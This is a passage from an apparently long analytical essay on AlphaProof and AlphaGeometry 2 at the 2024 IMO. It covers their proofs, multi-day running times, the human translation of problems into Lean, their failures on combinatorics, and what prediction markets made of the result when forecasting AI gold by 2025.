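One of any two different values of f(r) + f(−r) is therefore 0, so there are at most two values. An example with two values is the function ⌊x⌋ − (x − ⌊x⌋), the whole part of x minus its fractional part. For x = 2.3 it gives 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, and for x = −2.3 it gives −3 − 0.7 = −3.7, so the sum is −2. For whole numbers the sum is 0. The function satisfies the condition because the first equation holds whenever the fractional part of x is at least that of y, and the second holds otherwise.

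AlphaProof's proof that there are at most two values looks quite different. Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics, read it before the 2025 contest and found no general properties of f of the kind human solvers rely on. The proof starts from the answer 2 and substitutes one expression after another into the condition. Since the condition contains an "or", each substitution can split the argument into two cases, one for each equation. Ten splits could produce up to 1,024 cases, although many quickly end in a contradiction. AlphaProof kept substituting until it had closed every case.

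AlphaProof's training may have encouraged this style. It rewards short proofs, but when a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts towards its length. A proof with fifty cases of five steps each therefore scores as well as one with a single five-step case. A person who had to write out all fifty cases under time pressure would rather look for a general property.

In the thread that Wieser opened, van Doorn noted another oddity in the published proofs. The proof of Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. An induction usually proves a statement for one number after another, but this one has no purpose because all the substantive reasoning is in its first case. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought such code showed how little AlphaProof depended on imitating human proofs. Morrison thought it looked like the work of a system that had learned by playing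 against Lean.

### Grinding and insight

Burnham was disappointed by the solution to Problem 6. The problem was hard for people mainly because it requires many intermediate results under time pressure, and AlphaProof solved it through persistence. In Burnham's view, a system that can solve hard problems only when persistence is enough is not yet doing interesting mathematics.

Gowers sounded much more impressed. In DeepMind's announcement, he is quoted as saying that the program's ability to find "a non-obvious construction like this" was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. The announcement does not specify which construction he meant. The word usually refers to an object that a solver has to invent, and in Problem 6 AlphaProof had to find a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values, to show that the answer was not 1. If Gowers meant this function, he and Burnham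 were talking about different halves of the same solution, and both could be right.

He may also have been thinking of Problem 2, whose solution depends on M = ab + 1. Neither a nor b shares a factor with M, so there are arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1 when divided by M. For such an n, multiplying aⁿ⁻¹ + b by a gives aⁿ + ab, which leaves remainder 1 + (−1) = 0. M therefore divides aⁿ⁻¹ + b and, by the same argument, bⁿ⁻¹ + a, so it divides their greatest common divisor.

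If the sequence has stopped changing by then, M also divides the next two terms. The first implies that a and b both leave remainder −1 when divided by M, and the second implies that M divides a + b. M therefore divides 2, so ab + 1 = 2 and both numbers are 1. The rest is routine once a solver thinks of ab + 1, but that expression does not appear in the problem, and Chen knew of no solution that avoided it.

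Burnham credited AlphaProof with finding the number ab + 1 without help. He also tried the problem on OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 language model. It failed in about a dozen attempts, but wrote a valid proof in words when he suggested using ab + 1. So almost a year later, a good general model still could not find the idea without help, though it may have been close.

Marks at the IMO do not depend on elegance, so a forecaster had to ask how often laborious methods would be enough to solve a problem. Problem 6 is a functional equation, a type that Christiano had named in 2021 as suitable for machines. AlphaProof's solution was impressive for its length, but it did not show that a machine could solve hard problems of other types. AlphaProof did not solve Problem 3, which was the hardest problem of 2024 under the rule in Christiano's bet.

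### Three days against four and a half hours

Students have an average of 90 minutes per problem, while AlphaProof spent two to three days on each problem it solved. Gowers noted that some had taken more than 60 hours, and that human contestants with that much time per problem would undoubtedly have scored higher. Buzzard likewise asked in the Lean thread whether one could claim a silver medal after three days on one problem, and Wieser replied that medallists presumably also had to be human and under 20.

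If DeepMind had stopped after four and a half hours, its systems would have solved only the geometry problem, for 7 points. Even Problem 1, which most strong contestants find easy, took AlphaProof at least two days. This suggests that generating problem variants and training on them took much of the time, regardless of the problem's difficulty.

Gowers and Buzzard were right that AlphaProof's 28 points were not equivalent to a student's 28. But a forecast of gold in 2025 depends on whether a machine could find such proofs within the students' time limit by then, as the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet required, not on how well students would do with three days.

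Defenders of the result replied that the search could run in parallel. The Grand Challenge's rules allow using more chips to save time. This reply is strong for a plain tree search. If 100 chips need 60 hours to explore a set of independent branches, 1,400 chips could do it in less than four and a half hours. Hubert and colleagues also mention shorter waiting times as an advantage of running many independent attempts at once.

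Test-time training is harder to speed up in this way. Separate machines can try to prove different variants, but the network learns from their attempts in a sequence of updates, each starting from the network the previous one produced. The training helps because later attempts succeed by using what the network learned from earlier ones.

A standard formula known as Amdahl's law shows the effect. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence, using k times as many chips reduces the running time to

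s + (1 − s)/k

of what it was. Cutting 60 hours to four and a half means reducing the time to 7.5%. If more than 7.5% of AlphaProof's run was sequential, no number of chips could have achieved this without a change in the method.

DeepMind has not published how much of the three days went into attempts on variants and how much into training updates. The supplement to the paper by Hubert and colleagues lists 2.5 million training steps for test-time training, compared with 1 million for all of the main training. Completing all 2.5 million in three days would take about ten steps a second, and completing them in four and a half hours would take about 150. The contest runs may have needed far fewer steps, because the system stops working on a problem once it has a proof. More chips would have helped a great deal if most of the time went into attempts on variants, but much less if the updates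 were the bottleneck.

Others expected the time to fall simply because computers and programs get faster. Better chips alone could not have cut it enough in one year. Going from 60 hours to four and a half requires a speed-up of about 13 times, which would take more than seven years if chips doubled in speed every two years.

Software can improve much faster. DeepMind made some of Lean's most common tactics run up to six times as fast by compiling them differently. Training also reduces the search that a problem needs. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search steps each, a rate that earlier versions of the network could not reach even with far more search. These gains depend on continued development, and they shorten the runs only if they speed up the slow part of the process. In November 2025, Hubert and colleagues still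 listed the multi-day runs among AlphaProof's limitations.

A forecaster could also expect a different kind of system to avoid the long running time. In July 2024, Google DeepMind said it had tried a natural-language system based on Gemini on the same six problems. It reported "great promise" but gave no score or running time. Such a system needs neither a translation into Lean nor days of training on variants, so AlphaProof's 60 hours were weak evidence of how fast a natural-language system could become.

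## The translation into Lean and who found the answers

AlphaProof could not read the contest paper, so Lean experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as they came out, and AlphaProof worked from those versions. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said only that the problems were "manually translated". Some readers took this to mean that the translators had done part of the mathematics, or even supplied the answers.

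### Problem 6 in Lean

The theorem that DeepMind published for Problem 6 begins with a name and a new word:

```
theorem imo_2024_p6
  (IsAquaesulian : (ℚ → ℚ) → Prop)
```

ℚ stands for the rational numbers, so ℚ → ℚ means a function that turns rational numbers into rational numbers. "Aquaesulian" is the contest's invented name for the functions in this problem. A `Prop` is a statement that can be true or false, so the second line introduces a property that each function either has or lacks.

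The next part of the theorem defines an aquaesulian function as one for which, for every x and y, at least one of the problem's two equations holds. Lean users write `f y` for f(y), so the first equation becomes `f (x + f y) = f x + y`. The sign ∨ ("or") joins it to the second.

A colon then separates these assumptions from the claim to prove. With its middle part put into English, the claim is:

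```
  IsLeast {c | every aquaesulian f has at most c values} 2
```

The values are those that f(r) + f(−r) takes as r varies. The braces hold every whole number c that works as a limit, and `IsLeast` with the 2 at the end means that 2 is the smallest of them. The original has two conditions in place of the English. `Finite` requires each function to have finitely many of these values, and the number of them, `ncard`, must be at most c.

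A translator has to watch for details like the word `Finite`. In Lean, `ncard` returns 0 for an infinite set, so without `Finite` a function with infinitely many values would count as having none. The theorem would still be true, but a proof could skip part of the problem.

The English text of the problem in Chen's notes does not include the answer, 2. Compfiles' *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 6*, an independent Lean version, has the placeholder `sorry` where the answer would go, labelled "determine". DeepMind had published the finished theorem with the answer filled in, and some readers mistook this for the question.

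Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a later collection of IMO problems in Lean, also has the answers written into the theorems. Unlike the July 2024 theorem, the benchmark uses a tag called `answer()` to mark the part that a solver is supposed to find.

### The dispute over the answer

A commenter on Manifold noticed the 2 and objected that finding it is part of the problem. A LessWrong reader quoted the comment and argued that a bet on an AI silver in 2024 would have resolved "no", mainly because DeepMind had given the system the answers to Problems 1, 2 and 6. The reader thought this mattered more than the three days of computing, which more machines might have shortened.

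Another reader suggested that the system had generated many versions of the theorem, each with a different answer, and that DeepMind had published the one it managed to prove. Gowers had given a similar account on X. He explained that the system "wasn't told what to prove" but generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, eliminated lots of them with simple counterexamples and then worked on a small shortlist. The reader who had raised the objection marked it as "probably retracted".

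Lean users had settled whether AlphaProof was given the answers within an hour of the announcement. In the thread that Wieser started, Heather Macbeth asked whether AlphaProof had worked in "easy mode", with the answers supplied. Buzzard replied that it had not, and that he would otherwise have been "ripping the claim to shreds". Wieser then confirmed that AlphaProof had received statements with a blank in place of the answer. The confusion returned in November 2025, when a reader in Wieser's thread about the *Nature* paper asked how anyone could have found the answer to Problem 2, then noticed that the paper explained it.

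Problem 1 asks for the set of all numbers α with a certain property. A program could fill the blank with "the set of all α with that property", and Lean would accept the proof immediately because the two sides would be identical. This may be why Buzzard said in 2023 that he did not know how to formalize such tasks. Lean cannot check whether an answer merely restates the question, but a human judge can, and Gowers and Myers could see that "the even integers" was a real answer.

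### Five hundred guesses

According to Hubert and colleagues, the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 500 candidate answers for each problem that asked for an answer. The model saw some hand-written examples and could run Python programs, which presumably helped it work out small cases. DeepMind tuned this step to include the right answer among the candidates, even if most of them were wrong. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes on each candidate, trying to disprove the statement with that answer filled in.

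Wrong guesses for Problem 1 are easy to disprove. The guess "all integers" fails because with α = 1 and n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not divisible by 2. The guess "only 0" fails because α = 2 also works, since the sum 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1) is always divisible by n. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for Problem 1 and 98% of those for Problem 2. Out of 500 guesses for each problem, that leaves about five wrong ones for Problem 1 and ten for Problem 2.

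For Problem 6, AlphaProof disproved only 7% of the candidate answers, so Gowers' description of a small shortlist does not fit the hardest of the three problems. The form of the theorem may explain this. To refute the claim that the smallest limit is 5, AlphaProof would have to prove that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most four values for every aquaesulian function f, which is close to the hard half of the problem. An example can refute only guesses that are too low. For instance, the function f(x) = x is aquaesulian and always gives f(r) + f(−r) = 0, which is one value, so a limit of 0 is too low.

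AlphaProof therefore started its main work on Problem 6 with most of the wrong candidate answers not yet ruled out. DeepMind has not explained how it divided computing power among the candidates. Test-time training can work on several target statements at once, so AlphaProof did not have to try them one at a time.

Knowing the answer can help a contestant a great deal, because it keeps them from spending time trying to prove something false. But the answers to the problems AlphaProof solved in 2024 were easy to guess. Burnham, in *alphaproof and the imo*, noted that (1, 1) is the only pair that obviously works for Problem 2. He could not see how a person would arrive at 2 for Problem 6, but thought any list of several hundred guesses should include it.

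The answer to Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, was surprising and harder to guess. Burnham asked o4-mini-high for 300 likely answers and the right one was not among them, so he wondered whether AlphaProof had missed it too. Hubert and colleagues have since reported that Gemini's list did include the right answer, as it did for every problem that asked for one, but AlphaProof still did not solve Problem 5. Had DeepMind supplied all the answers, it would have saved some computing but probably not changed the score.

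### What the translators contributed

The Lean translation of Problem 6 adds no mathematical ideas to the English text. The human solution depends on several facts about aquaesulian functions, for instance that different inputs give different outputs, and none of these facts appears in the Lean statement.

A translator who knows how to solve a problem could also help the solver in a less obvious way, by stating the problem in a form that is easier to work with. Myers, who had translated the non-geometry problems on the 2024 shortlist into Lean himself, said in Wieser's thread that his statement of a problem came out differently when he also wrote a solution in Lean, because he moved some of the conditions into separate definitions that made the solution easier to write. DeepMind's practice of putting everything into one theorem leaves less room for this kind of help.

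People contributed in two other ways. The proofs that DeepMind published in July 2024 contain English comments that Lean experts added afterwards for human readers. Before the contest, DeepMind had also extended Lean's library with about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics for routine manipulations. These additions were general tools that helped AlphaProof about as much as a good textbook helps a student, and Mathlib has since adopted many of them.

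### How well a machine could translate

DeepMind already had an automatic translator, the fine-tuned version of Gemini that had produced AlphaProof's 80 million training statements. The translator was first trained on about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. It then translated problems for which an expert translation existed, and a low-powered version of AlphaProof tried to prove the two translations equivalent. If it succeeded, the new translation was added to the training examples, which eventually numbered about 70,000.

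Before the contest, DeepMind tested the translator on 50 IMO problems from even-numbered years between 2000 and 2022, listed in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues. The translator submitted one version of each problem, which a panel of about three Lean experts judged. The translator got 60% right overall, with 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics. These percentages match 13 out of 16, 10 out of 13 and 7 out of 21, so a few different problems could have changed them noticeably.

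An error rate of 40% is tolerable in training, because a mistranslated problem still gives AlphaProof something to prove or disprove. At the contest, a mistranslation could have led AlphaProof to spend three days proving the wrong statement. Lean would have accepted the proof, but the judges would have given it no points. DeepMind's equivalence test could not have prevented this, because it compares a translation with one known to be correct, and a new problem has no correct translation until somebody writes one.

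Hubert and colleagues say DeepMind used human translators because they had consulted Gowers and Myers, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. The test results make it plausible that DeepMind wanted to avoid bad translations, but this is an inference. Burnham assumed this was the reason, and a LessWrong reader thought DeepMind would not want to risk its one attempt of the year on even a 2% chance of a bad translation.

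DeepMind also ran the translator on the contest problems as a side experiment, and it correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. AlphaProof could therefore have earned the same 21 points without human translators, provided someone knew which translations to trust. This was partly luck. At the rates in the test, the chance of getting all three right is about 51% (0.813 × 0.813 × 0.769), if the errors are independent. For all five non-geometry problems, it is about 6%.

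*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a method that used OpenAI's models to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. People no longer had to write the Lean statements, but they still had to check that the statements had the intended meaning.

### Whether a formal statement is easier to solve

Hubert and colleagues compare the translation into Lean with the translations that contestants receive in their own languages. The comparison works well for Problems 1, 2 and 6. Lean's library already defines sums, divisors and functions, so the translator can follow the English almost word for word. The Lean version would not help a student solve the problem, and most students would find it harder to read.

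It works less well for Problem 5, which asks about strategies. The translator has to decide what kind of mathematical object a strategy is, and DeepMind's experts failed to produce a correct version on the first day. Making that decision is already part of the work of understanding the problem. AlphaProof did not solve Problem 5, so this help did not raise its score, but it might raise the score of a system that reached gold by solving a similar problem.

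The main benefit of a formal statement for a machine is that Lean checks every attempt, which students do not have during the exam. But this advantage comes from working in Lean, so AlphaProof would also have had it with a correct machine translation.

### How much the caveat should have lowered a forecast

The IMO Grand Challenge's draft rules, which Christiano and Yudkowsky largely used, allow Lean input, and somebody has to write the Lean statements. A forecaster who used those rules therefore had no reason to lower the probability of gold because humans had translated the problems. Only the mistaken belief that DeepMind had supplied the answers would have justified a lower forecast.

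Under rules that do not allow formal input, such as those of the AIMO Prize, a system like AlphaProof needs its own translator, which must correctly translate every problem the system needs to solve for gold. Suppose it reaches gold by solving one combinatorics problem in addition to the types it solved in 2024. DeepMind's translator would get all four non-geometry problems right about 17% of the time (0.51 × 0.333), which would cut the probability of gold by five sixths.

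That is too harsh for a forecast about 2025, since DeepMind had a year to improve the translator. If it translated each problem correctly 90% of the time, it would get all four right about 66% of the time, and the cut would be about a third. Forecasters in July 2024 had to guess at such figures because DeepMind had not published the test results. But they knew that DeepMind used the translator for training and had people translate the contest problems, which was a good reason to expect the translator to make some errors.

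A natural-language system needs no translator, so the cut applies only to the part of a forecast that depends on Lean. If a forecaster gave gold a 30% chance, with 20 percentage points for a system that works in Lean and 10 for one that works in natural language, cutting the Lean part by a third would lower the total to about 23%.

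## One geometry problem solved and two combinatorics problems missed

DeepMind gave the geometry problem, Problem 4, not to AlphaProof but to AlphaGeometry 2, which solved it in 19 seconds. In 2024 Lean's library lacked basic notions of olympiad geometry such as the incircle, the circle that touches all three sides of a triangle. Hubert and colleagues say that this made many geometry questions impractical even to state in Lean. DeepMind had no comparable specialised system for combinatorics, and AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A similar system's chances in 2025 therefore depended heavily on which subjects that year's Olympiad would favour.

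### How AlphaGeometry 2 works

AlphaGeometry 2 uses its own small language for points, lines and circles. Its deduction engine applies a fixed set of rules to the facts given in a problem, adds each new fact to them, and repeats until the rules produce nothing new. An algebra routine tracks known equations between angles and between lengths. It also uses the logarithms of lengths, because these turn ratios into differences that the same routine can handle.

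On its own, the engine solves 16 of the 50 problems in DeepMind's test set. It often gets stuck because a proof needs a point that the problem does not mention, such as a midpoint, and none of its rules can add one. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model based on Gemini proposes these extra points. The engine then runs again with the new point, and if it still cannot reach the conclusion, the model proposes another.

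*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model learned to do this without any human problems. A program draws a random diagram, and the engine deduces every fact it can from the diagram. For each fact, the program works backwards to find the points and steps that the proof needs. Some of these points are needed for the proof but not for stating the fact, so they serve as examples of useful extra points. This method produced about 300 million theorems.

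Before proposing a point, the model receives three lists of facts. The first contains what the engine has already proved, and the second contains what would also follow if the conclusion were true. The third contains further facts that hold when the program measures the diagram. These are probably true but unproved, so they hint at what an extra point should achieve.

The system runs several searches at once. Some explore many proposals to a depth of four, while others follow fewer proposals to a depth of ten. After a failed attempt, the system saves any facts that the engine proved about the original diagram so that all the other searches can use them. It leaves out facts about the added point, which don't apply to searches that haven't added that point. In a test on 25 IMO problems, the engine took about 3.4 seconds, while its predecessor took almost 20 minutes.

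### Point E

Problem 4 concerns a triangle ABC in which AB is the shortest side and BC the longest. The incircle has centre I, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle. The line AI meets the circumcircle again at P. Contestants had to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

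The first AlphaGeometry could not have attempted this problem, because its language could not represent equations that add angles. For people, the angle KIL is the awkward part, because midpoints and incircles have little to do with each other. Students typically resort to trigonometry or coordinates.

AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line BI so that the angle AEB is a right angle. L is the midpoint of AB, the hypotenuse of the right triangle AEB, so it is equally far from A and E. Since P is equally far from I and C, the triangles ALE and IPC are both isosceles. They are similar because their angles at L and P both equal the original triangle's angle at B. The triangles ABE and YBI are also similar, since each has a right angle and an angle half the original triangle's angle at B.

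The engine then compares ratios of sides to prove that triangle ALI is similar to CPX and that AKI is similar to BPY. The line AI divides angle KIL into two parts, which by these similarities equal the angles at X and Y in triangle PXY. The third angle of that triangle is YPX, so angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the system's solutions, including this one, but a later result suggests a more modest reading. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that a deduction engine with randomly added points could solve 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry solved with its trained language model. Hand-written rules for choosing points raised the score to 28, and the same method solved the 2024 and 2025 geometry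 problems within 20 seconds each. If good guesses and a fast engine are enough for geometry, success there is weak evidence of a machine's ability to find ideas in other areas.

AlphaGeometry 2's record is strong evidence about the seven or fourteen points that geometry is worth. According to Google DeepMind, before the contest the system could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years, while its predecessor could solve 53%. The February 2025 paper gives final figures for the contests from 2000 to 2024 of 42 out of 50 (84%) for AlphaGeometry 2 and 27 out of 50 (54%) for its predecessor. An average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

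The system's language could not express six of the eight problems it missed, for example because they involve inequalities or an unspecified number of points. The other two, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, require advanced techniques that the engine lacks. On 30 of the hardest problems that the IMO had shortlisted but never used, it solved 20. Forecasters could therefore count on the geometry points in most years, but not all.

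### The snail and the counting sequence

Problem 5 is about a snail named Turbo on a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo starts in the first row and tries to reach the last, moving between cells that share a side. When it meets a monster, it returns to the first row and starts a new attempt, but the monsters stay where they are. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough.

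The answer is 3 attempts, although trying the columns one after another could take 2,023. On its first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until it finds the monster there. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, so Turbo only has to get around the monster by stepping down into the third row on its left or right and then moving back under it. The third row has only one monster, so at most one of the two detours can fail.

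If the first monster is at the edge of the board, Turbo can pass it on only one side. Turbo then goes down a diagonal staircase away from that edge. If a monster stops it in some row, the rest of the row is safe. On the third attempt, Turbo enters this row just before the monster, walks back along it to the edge column, whose only monster is now above it, and goes straight down. Two attempts are not always enough, because Turbo may meet a monster in the first cell it enters in the second row, and on the next attempt in the first cell it enters in the third row.

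This solution uses no theorems at all. A solver has to notice how much one discovered monster reveals about its row and column.

Problem 3 is about an infinite sequence that begins with any finite list of positive integers. After that, each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. If the list is just 1, the sequence continues

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 1, …

The terms in odd positions keep growing after the start, while those in even positions are always 1. Contestants had to prove that for every starting list, either the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle.

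The usual solutions to Problem 3 first show that the sequence settles into alternating between large and small numbers, then that the small ones repeat. Each stage needs several intermediate results, and the problem statement contains no hint of them. Solvers often invent a diagram to keep track of which numbers have appeared how often. Problem 3 also has no equations like those in Problem 6, where AlphaProof could at least keep substituting expressions.

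According to Epoch AI, students found Problems 2 and 5 about equally hard, with roughly a third getting full marks on each. Problems 3 and 6 were also similarly hard, and very few students solved either. AlphaProof solved Problems 2 and 6 but missed Problems 5 and 3, the combinatorics problem in each pair, so difficulty for humans does not explain its failures.

### Why AlphaProof failed at combinatorics

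Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) suggested that combinatorics problems might be too hard to translate into Lean. Problem 5, which DeepMind's experts could not translate on the first day, fits this explanation. A translator has to define a strategy as a rule that uses everything Turbo has learned from earlier attempts to choose the next path. The theorem must cover all strategies and all arrangements of monsters.

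Difficulty of translation explains the failure on Problem 3 much less well, because the problem involves only a sequence and a count, which Lean can express easily. The benchmark results are stronger evidence against this explanation. Experts had already translated all 77 combinatorics problems in DeepMind's collection of past IMO problems, but AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of them, compared with more than 70% in algebra and in number theory. Translation alone cannot account for that gap. Lean may still be an awkward language for the proofs, though, because a formal proof has to specify every move of a path around a monster that a person can picture.

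Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, argued that Problems 3 and 5 required more creativity than the ones AlphaProof solved. Combinatorics problems often have unusual setups, so background knowledge helps less and solvers need an idea specific to that problem. Christiano had said much the same about what he called ad hoc problems.

The effect of extra computing supports this view. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved about three fifths of the number theory problems it had missed with the least. The published totals imply that its success rate in combinatorics rose only from about 12% to 20%, so it solved roughly a tenth of the problems it had missed. Longer searches and training on variants helped much less where a proof depended on an unusual idea.

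Language models that read the problems in English had similar trouble, which cannot have been due to Lean. Burnham gave Problem 5 to OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times in 2025, and the model never solved it.

A shortage of training data may also have contributed. DeepMind's automatic translator did worst on combinatorics, so AlphaProof probably trained on fewer faithful versions of those problems. This evidence is indirect, because DeepMind has not published how its 80 million training statements were split between subjects. Geometry has no such shortage, since random diagrams can supply as many examples as needed. But o4-mini-high had far more ordinary mathematical text to learn from than AlphaProof had Lean proofs, and it also failed the snail problem.

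In February 2025, *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* reported proofs of both 2024 combinatorics problems. The method uses a language model to turn a problem into a game, then trains a program to play it. The results help the language model find an answer and write a proof. This suggests that machines can get some of the missing insight from experiments, as students do when they try small boards. However, solutions to the 2024 problems had been public for about half a year, so the result is weaker evidence than a success during the contest would have been.

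Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If Lean was the main obstacle, a natural-language system could avoid it, and if training data was scarce, another year of training might be enough. The explanation that these problems need unusual ideas has the best support, since it applies to both combinatorics problems and both kinds of system. But it is the least useful for forecasting, because it describes what people find hard about the problems and doesn't indicate how long machines will need to learn to solve them.

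### Gold without combinatorics

A system that solves every problem except those in combinatorics scores 28 in a year with two combinatorics problems and 35 in a year with one. The table compares these maximum scores with the gold thresholds in IMO's *Results*. The subjects up to 2024 follow Chen's unofficial labels. The 2025 paper had two combinatorics problems, 1 and 6.

| Year | Gold threshold | Combinatorics problems | Maximum without them | Enough for gold? |
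|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26 | 1 | 35 | yes |
| 2016 | 29 | 2 | 28 | no |
| 2017 | 25 | 2 | 28 | yes |
| 2018 | 31 | 2 | 28 | no |
| 2019 | 31 | 2 | 28 | no |
| 2020 | 31 | 3 | 21 | no |
| 2021 | 24 | 1 | 35 | yes |
| 2022 | 34 | 2 | 28 | no |
| 2023 | 32 | 1 | 35 | yes |
| 2024 | 29 | 2 | 28 | no |
| 2025 | 35 | 2 | 28 | no |

Such a system could have won gold in four of the eleven years. Some labels are debatable. For example, Chen counts Problem 6 of 2015 as algebra, while the juror who debated with Christiano in 2022 counted it as combinatorics. Labeling it combinatorics would lower the maximum for 2015 to 28, which is still enough for gold.

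By Burnham's count, four full solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025 (2015, 2017 and 2021). The table adds 2023, when gold required five solutions but the exam had only one combinatorics problem. However, Problem 6 that year was one of the two geometry problems that AlphaGeometry 2 tried and failed to solve, so DeepMind's systems would probably have missed gold in 2023 too, which brings the count back to three.

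Christiano's estimate in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* is lower, at 10% to 20% of years, because his list of machine-friendly problems includes only geometry, the easy Problems 1 and 4, and a few types of algebra and number theory. He called the list a "pretty good match" for what DeepMind's systems solved in 2024.

On a strict reading of the list, only 2015 remains. In 2017, gold also required Problem 6, a number theory question about polynomials that fits none of his types. His list covers three problems in 2021, when gold required four, and four in 2023, when gold required five. One year in eleven is 9%, just below his range.

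The table also counts every problem outside combinatorics as solved, but AlphaProof could not be expected to solve them all. A rough correction treats the problems as independent and uses the benchmark rates of 72.6% for algebra, 75.7% for number theory and 84% for geometry. The chance of gold is then 69% in 2015, 35% in 2017, 68% in 2021 and zero in the other years, if Problem 6 of 2023 counts as a certain failure. The average over the eleven years is 16%, or 13% if Problem 6 of 2015 counts as combinatorics. Both figures are within Christiano's range, although he used a different method.

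AlphaProof could solve some combinatorics problems, however, and giving it a 20.3% chance on each one raises the average chance of gold to about 26%. These calculations ignore how hard each problem was. The success rates come from benchmark runs with far more computing than a student's time limit might allow, and DeepMind published them only in November 2025. Still, the calculations suggest that an unimproved system had perhaps a one in four chance of gold on a typical paper, even without a time limit.

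A system that also solves the easy combinatorics problems, those in the first slot of each day, could reach the gold threshold in 2018, 2022 and 2025 as well, which makes seven years out of eleven. It would not need to solve a problem like the snail in any of those seven years. Forecasters who expected no progress on hard combinatorics could still have good reason to expect gold fairly soon.

### The missing point

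AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 in 2024, one point below the gold threshold of 29, but without partial credit they needed a fifth complete solution to reach it. The same score would have left them equally far from gold in 2025, when the threshold was 35, because every threshold from 29 to 35 requires five solutions.

A student with 28 points could have reached 29 with a useful intermediate result on another problem. Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's lead developers, later said that the DeepMind team had thought AlphaProof might be near a result worth one point on Problem 3. They let it run for an extra day, but it made no further progress.

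If the judges had awarded that point, DeepMind could have announced a gold-medal score, though the system's ability would have been almost exactly the same. That score would not have counted for Christiano's bet, because the terms give no partial credit, and the running time would have ruled it out anyway.

None of the rules that Myers tested would have lowered the Jury's threshold for gold to 28.

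Two combinatorics problems is normal for one paper, but in 2024 both were hard. The only other papers since 2015 with two combinatorics problems that Chen rates 35M or higher were those of 2017 and 2020. Burnham therefore thought AlphaProof had been "a bit unlucky".

The chance of gold depends on the mix of subjects. At the benchmark rates, DeepMind's systems would win gold about 14% of the time on an exam with the same subjects as in 2024 and a threshold that requires five solutions. Replacing one of the combinatorics problems with an algebra problem would raise this to about 32%, without any change in the systems.

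## The first judgments, July to September 2024

### The market's reaction

The play-money market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, rose in two steps. The list of news items on its page shows rises of 20 and 30 percentage points. The list includes an online article, later retracted, that reported DeepMind's silver before the company did, followed by a link to DeepMind's announcement with the comment "It's over".

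The layout is ambiguous because most of the figures stand between two items. Each figure must belong to the item above it, because by early 2025 the list ended with a figure of 7 points and no item after it. The retracted article therefore gets 20 points and DeepMind's announcement gets 30. If the figures belonged to the items below them, the 30 points would go to OpenAI's o1, a language model released in September 2024.

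A LessWrong reader quoted the price as 69% on 25 July. Working backwards from there gives the following steps.

| News | Price before | Price after | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted article | 19% | 39% | 2.7 |
| DeepMind's announcement | 39% | 69% | 3.5 |
| Both together | 19% | 69% | 9.5 |

The article and the announcement reported the same result, so they count as one piece of evidence that arrived in two stages. If traders would have gone back to 19% after learning it was false, a price of 39% means they gave the article a 40% chance of being true (0.4 × 69% + 0.6 × 19% = 39%).

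Since no probability can exceed 100%, a ratio of 9.5 implies that the traders gave a silver in 2024 at most an 11% chance (1/9.5) if gold were to come only after 2025. That is not unreasonable, since in 2022 Christiano had guessed 20% for a bronze or silver over four contests, and a silver in one particular year is much less likely. With a ratio of 9.5, someone who still held Christiano's 8% for gold should have moved to 45%, and someone at Yudkowsky's 16% should have moved to 64%.

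The estimate hardly depends on the reader's 69%, since the ratio is 10.5 if the price after the news was 65% and 9 if it was 75%. It depends more on how Manifold measured the changes. If the 30 points already include the 20, the price started at 39% and the ratio is only 3.5. The market's title also changed to "by the end of 2025" on the day of the announcement, so part of the rise may have come from traders who had thought the 2025 contest did not count.

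In September the price was still about 70%. One trader had a standing order to bet 10,000 units of play money against gold at 72%, which would have slowed any further rise. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, another trader suggested that the time limit explained why the price was no higher. Others mentioned the possibility of an unlucky mix of problems, or that DeepMind might decide a second attempt would cost too much. The *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) of MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, noted the rise and repeated the two men's forecasts without declaring a winner.

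The effect on Metaculus is harder to isolate. Its recorded forecasts of when an open-source AI would win gold are from November 2021 and early October 2024, too far apart to show how much of the shift came in July. In October, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability before March 2025 and half before July 2026. That implies roughly 40% by the end of 2025, if the probability is spread evenly between those dates. Manifold's price of about 70% also covered closed systems. The two forecasts are consistent if an AI that won gold in time had a little over a 50% chance of being open-source.

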